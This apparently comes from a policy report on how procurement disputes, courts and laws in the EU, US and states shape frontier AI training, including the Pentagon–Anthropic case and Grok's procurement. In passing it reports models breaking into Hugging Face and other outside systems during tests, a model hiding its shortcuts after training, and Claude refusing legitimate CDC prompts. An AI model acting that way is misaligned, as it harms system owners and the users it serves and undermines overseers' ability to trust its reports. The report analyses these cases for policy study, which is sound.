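On 8 July 2025 the Grok account on X praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed instructions it had added outside the underlying language model, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. On 14 July the Defense Department announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, similar to its agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

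In August the consumer group Public Citizen and allied organisations asked the budget office to keep Grok out of the government. They argued that a chatbot with this record was neither truthful nor neutral, and so did not meet the requirements of the president's order. In September the government's purchasing agency made Grok available to every federal agency for 42 cents each. The groups repeated their request in early 2026, after Grok had produced the sexualised images described earlier.

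The complaint is stronger as a political argument than as a legal one. The Defense Department chose xAI before Trump signed the order, and the purchasing agency made its deal before Vought issued the guidance that put the principles into contracts. Even under that guidance, an agency has grounds to terminate a contract when the seller refuses to correct a problem, and xAI had removed the instructions. But even without these rules, an administration that cared most about truthful and neutral models could have declined to buy Grok.

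The episode also shows that the tests offer little protection. Grok 4 came second in Anthropic's comparison four months after the Grok account praised Hitler. A few lines in a system prompt can undo what a model learnt in training, so a buyer needs to test the finished service and keep testing it. The memo gives agency staff a way to report bad answers but gives outsiders no right to a decision on a complaint. No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract over a breach of either principle.

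### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began over what the military could do with a model, not over Executive Order 14319. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025, and it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million that July. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. In the autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI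 makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

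The agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the wider measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because contractors and other customers might leave as well. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had still not accepted the term by September, although, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it estimated that it had already lost billions of dollars in business.

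Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, but found that these measures went far beyond that. The law in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic was not one.

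On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law at issue covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its use, and that the majority thought good intentions made no difference. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law wasn't meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

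Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. A group of former officials also supports a rehearing, warning that the decision will "threaten all defense contractors", according to an October DefenseScoop article by Vincent (2026).

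### Contract terms or training?

The two restrictions that Anthropic kept were contract terms. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. It also found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. To change how Claude behaves, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Hegseth asked Anthropic to retrain Claude.

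The government argued that it had reason to distrust Anthropic because the company could secretly build "its moral and policy judgments" into a future version of Claude, whatever the contract allowed. The appeals court took this argument seriously, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude each time it trains a new version and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court also pointed to restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

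One such incident looks less alarming in the district court's account. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The argument about future training would apply to almost any supplier. OpenAI and Google also train new versions of their models, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, used the same phrase about Claude at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If control over training is enough to make a developer a risk, developers that want military contracts have a reason to train their models to refuse less, even if nobody asks them to.

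Thayer (2026), who supports the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An army does need to know what its software will refuse to do. The department already tests each version before use, which can reveal some refusals, but the tests could miss a rare one that later occurs during an operation.

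Claude Gov is better evidence than the dispute is that a buyer can change how a model behaves. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the model refuses less often when working with classified material. This probably reflects different post-training. The government got this change through ordinary business, months before anyone made threats, and Anthropic's other customers kept the standard model.

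The department has since turned to other suppliers. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was also beginning to use "military-tuned" versions of leading models. If developers can keep making separate versions at a reasonable cost, the military's preferences don't have to affect the models that everyone else uses.

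## Do rules at release come too late? Early effects of laws on frontier models

The US Defense Department tested each new version of Claude before anyone there used it, but Anthropic had already finished training it. Most duties in laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) also come late. They take effect around release, when the developer has already spent most of what the model will cost to build.

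A model can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. When staff use a model internally, they may give it access to systems that no customer can reach.

### Why a late demand favours a quick fix

Suppose a developer is about to spend $500 million on pretraining, and a regulator wants to stop the model from helping anyone make a dangerous virus. Any of three measures would satisfy the regulator. The developer could remove the relevant text from the training data for $5 million, train the model to refuse for $20 million, or build a filter for $15 million. The $5 million is 1 per cent of the cost of pretraining, roughly in line with the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues.

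Now suppose the regulator raises the problem only a month before release. Cleaner data will help only if the developer repeats pretraining, which delays the release by six months. New post-training delays it by two months. Each month of delay costs the developer $50 million in sales.

| Fix (costs in $ million) | Known before training | Demanded a month before release |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the pretraining data | 5 | 805 |
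| Change post-training | 20 | 120 |
| Add a filter | 15 | 15 |

A developer that learns about the rule before pretraining cleans its data; otherwise, it adds a filter. The numbers are invented, but for any large model, repeating pretraining will cost far more than adding a filter.

A demand that comes too late for one model may still affect the next, if the developer expects the regulator to ask again and starts the next model from new pretraining. If the developer builds several releases on the same base model, all of them may need the filter.

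### Where Europe's code reaches into training

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice or in some other way. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), a web edition by one of the experts who led the drafting, contains the full text. Several measures in the code's Safety and Security chapter apply before release.

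| Measure | What a signatory agrees to do | Connection to training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Run lighter tests at set points, which it can define by computing power used or stage of development | Can reveal problems during training |
| 3.1 | Gather background information, for example by checking training data for tampering | Covers training data, but as an optional method |
| 3.2 | Test the model's tendencies as well as its abilities | Measures some of the results of training |
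| 4.2 | Continue to develop, release or use a model only if the risk is acceptable | Can halt development |
| 5.1 | Reduce risk by appropriate means, such as cleaning training data, fine-tuning the model to refuse, or filtering | Makes training one option among several |
| 7.1 | Report the training method and data, and the principles the model should follow | Disclosure |
| 7.3 | Report test results, safety measures and their limits, and plans for the next six months | Disclosure, including future development |

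The code comes much closer to addressing alignment than China's content standard does. Its list of tendencies that could create systemic risk includes misalignment with human intent, deception, harmful resistance to having goals changed, and "colluding" with other AI systems. Its examples of data cleaning include removing data that might lead a model to write out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

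However, the code doesn't set an acceptable level for any of these tendencies, and a developer that finds one of them in its model can add a filter instead of retraining. Measure 4.2 could stop a training run, but that depends on the developer's own tests and criteria.

The code also addresses two weaknesses of ordinary tests. After release, signatories normally have to give some independent evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, including any written reasoning it produces. Comparing this version with the public one shows how much the safety measures contribute, though not always whether they are in the weights or in a filter. Signatories also promise not to train on the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train to the test.

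### When the regulator finds out

The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. A signatory deals with it in this order:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. It settles its safety framework, a document describing how it manages risk, within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five working days.
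3. It submits a report on the model by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter report that day and the full one up to 15 working days later.
4. It updates the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable, with some exceptions.

The developer may send the first notice while it is still training the model, but the notice need not describe the training in detail. Officials may not read how the developer trained the model until the day of its public release, or three weeks later. The developer also doesn't need their approval to release the model, though it would in China.

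The plans for the next six months are more useful for influencing training, because officials can raise concerns before the developer carries out those plans. In the framework, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. A good estimate would give the AI Office time to decide which tests it wants.

Models that never reach the market are a bigger gap. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act's duties fall on a "provider", a company that puts a model on the market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a model it keeps for its own work. Signatories must report how they use a model to develop or oversee other models,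 but only once they are putting that model on the market.

### Internal use in California, New York and Illinois

California came close to regulating training directly. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a safety protocol before they started training, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

SB 53, which became law the following year, applies later in a model's development but does cover internal deployment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a frontier model or using one extensively inside the company, the developer must set out its risk assessments and safeguards in the framework and explain why it considers them adequate. For internal use, the framework must address the risk that a model will get around the company's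 oversight.

California's *SB 53* also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic, confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal use. Amendments removed that duty and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis from the California State Assembly. For a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion, $1 million is 0.02 per cent of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine would be about 150 times as large.

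*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency alone isn't enough, but notes that SB 53 makes developers legally accountable for their own commitments. This could help protect good training practices, since a company that had promised to test a model halfway through training couldn't quietly stop. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may also be able to argue that a short test, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, isn't extensive internal use.

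New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements of the three laws as nearly identical, so the laws probably also have similar effects on training. They differ mainly in who checks the developer's account.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
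|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must let staff raise concerns anonymously and send them monthly updates. An engineer who sees a training run going wrong could use this channel months before release. An auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, but if the auditor only compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy.

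AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) similarly describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and relying on the state to check their claims. The paper says California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. If that happened, much of the risk would arise inside companies, before any release.

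### The Commission's first requests

The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes, restrict access to the market and impose fines. It can fine a company just for refusing to answer, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

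The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents developers, so this is a view from their side.

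In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. It did not send these questions to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

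The copyright requests directly concern training data and could lead a developer to leave out books or websites when it trains its next model. The other topics Virkkunen listed mostly concern security, testing and monitoring. She did not mention what developers reward in post-training, although the Commission could ask about that under the same powers.

Critics want the Commission to move faster. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learnt of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). In November, three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they asked the Commission to use all its powers, from testing models to removing them from the market. They also wanted the EU to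 check what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

Verification requires staff, and when the code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. Without more staff or a higher threshold, officials would have little time to examine each model's training.

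The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for only four months, and developers plan training further ahead than that. Models released this autumn can therefore show little about the effect of enforcement but more about the effect of the rules themselves, because developers have known the final code since July 2025.

### Rules that matched existing practice

A developer may comply with a law by carrying on as before. Stelling, Yang and colleagues, in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), compared a draft of the code's safety chapter with companies' published documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. A relevant passage doesn't prove that a company would have complied, or even that it did what it had written. Still, a signatory's safety framework from 2026 is poor evidence of the code's effect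 unless somebody compares it with what the company published before.

The law may have influenced even the earlier documents. The AI Act took effect in 2024, and companies had seen drafts of the code before Stelling and colleagues finished their comparison. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies had also promised to publish safety frameworks. Some may have wanted to show governments that strict laws were unnecessary.

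Companies also influenced lawmakers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It finds that American states' strictest proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, a requirement that none of the newer state bills includes. Lawmakers in California and New York also considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. Laws that came out of this process were unlikely to force large changes in training.

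OpenAI's documents allow a before-and-after comparison. The company last revised its voluntary safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the European code. According to OpenAI (2026), the new document applies relevant parts of the older policy to specific legal duties.

The law clearly affected the new document, which covers the same four risks that the code requires signatories to consider: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of the cyber risk repeats much of the code's wording. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its voluntary policy tracked, so the code is probably why the new document, a year later, includes manipulation. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and thinks monitoring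 after release may deal with it better than testing before release.

OpenAI's voluntary policy is stronger on training than its legal document. The policy requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability, "irrespective of deployment plans". The legal document covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the risk is that they get around oversight. Its section on safety measures mentions monitoring, classifiers and human review, but no method of training. OpenAI says it will keep using both documents, and the AI Office sees a fuller version of the European framework than the public does. Still, OpenAI named the newer legal document as its framework under California's law, rather than the older policy with the clearer promise about development.

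OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) two days before enforcement began. This was a good opportunity to describe changes in how it trains models, but it didn't mention any. The company wrote that it had strengthened its approach in line with the EU's rules. Most of its examples, including testing before release, published reports on new models and the Model Spec, were older than the code. Its main example of adapting to new risks was a programme that gives vetted security workers access to its most advanced cyber models.

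Meta offers another comparison, because it refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that the code went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI announced that month, in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, that it intended to sign. If the code had a large effect of its own, signatories should have changed more than Meta did. But Meta still has to comply with the Act and with California's law, so the comparison can't measure the effects of those laws. Both groups had incidents in the summer of 2026, when, according to Huxiu, Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude were among the models that broke into outside systems during tests. Signing did not prevent such incidents, though three companies are too few to tell whether it made them less likely.

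### American reviews before release

The US has no federal law like the AI Act, but the federal government became more involved after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release. President Trump's order in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

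The known results of this kind of testing are mostly changes to the systems around the model. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day, which is too little time to retrain a large model. Anthropic said the same month that testing by CAISI and its British counterpart had led it to restructure the safeguards that screen conversations. These were useful improvements, and the classifiers behind such safeguards need their own training, but neither company reported changing its main model.

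Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use on 9 June 2026. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos or Fable. The safeguards and the directive both controlled who could use a dangerous ability, but left the ability in the model's weights.

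That may have been the right choice. A company looking for flaws in its own software needs much the same skills as an attacker, so training those skills away would have hurt defenders too. That reasoning doesn't apply to a tendency to deceive, which no customer needs. A reviewer who found such a tendency shortly before release would have a much stronger reason to ask for retraining, but the developer would still have the same financial reason to offer a filter instead.

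No public evidence shows that a federal review led OpenAI or Anthropic to retrain a model before its release in 2026. This may have happened without being reported, because companies and the government keep much of this work confidential. But a voluntary scheme gives reviewers little power to insist on an expensive change.

### Documents, testing, access and training

| Kind of change | Evidence | Likely cause |
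|---|---|---|
| Documents | OpenAI's new framework covers the code's four risks and repeats some of its wording | The laws, very probably |
| Testing | More companies agreed to federal tests, but developers already tested models before release | Partly government pressure |
| Access and filters | Anthropic restricted Mythos and sent some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, and the government blocked foreign users | The companies' own decisions, and the export directive |
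| Training | OpenAI and Anthropic changed some training after the summer's incidents, but neither credited these laws | The incidents, more probably |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table, partly because outsiders can see a document much more easily than a training run. A developer might have cleaned its data or added safety examples because of the code and told only the AI Office. But companies like to publicise safety work, and OpenAI's account in July would have been an obvious place to mention it. So the laws have probably had little effect on training so far, though outsiders could have missed a moderate one.

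The code may already be making training easier to examine. Under the code, signatories should describe the limits of their safety measures, such as training that makes bad behaviour harder to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, whose title closely matches that of the report signatories must submit, gave figures for the training run in which a mistaken penalty made a model stop mentioning its shortcuts. Google might have published these figures anyway. But if the code prompted Google to publish them, a rule that applies at release has given other developers a warning they can use before their next training run.
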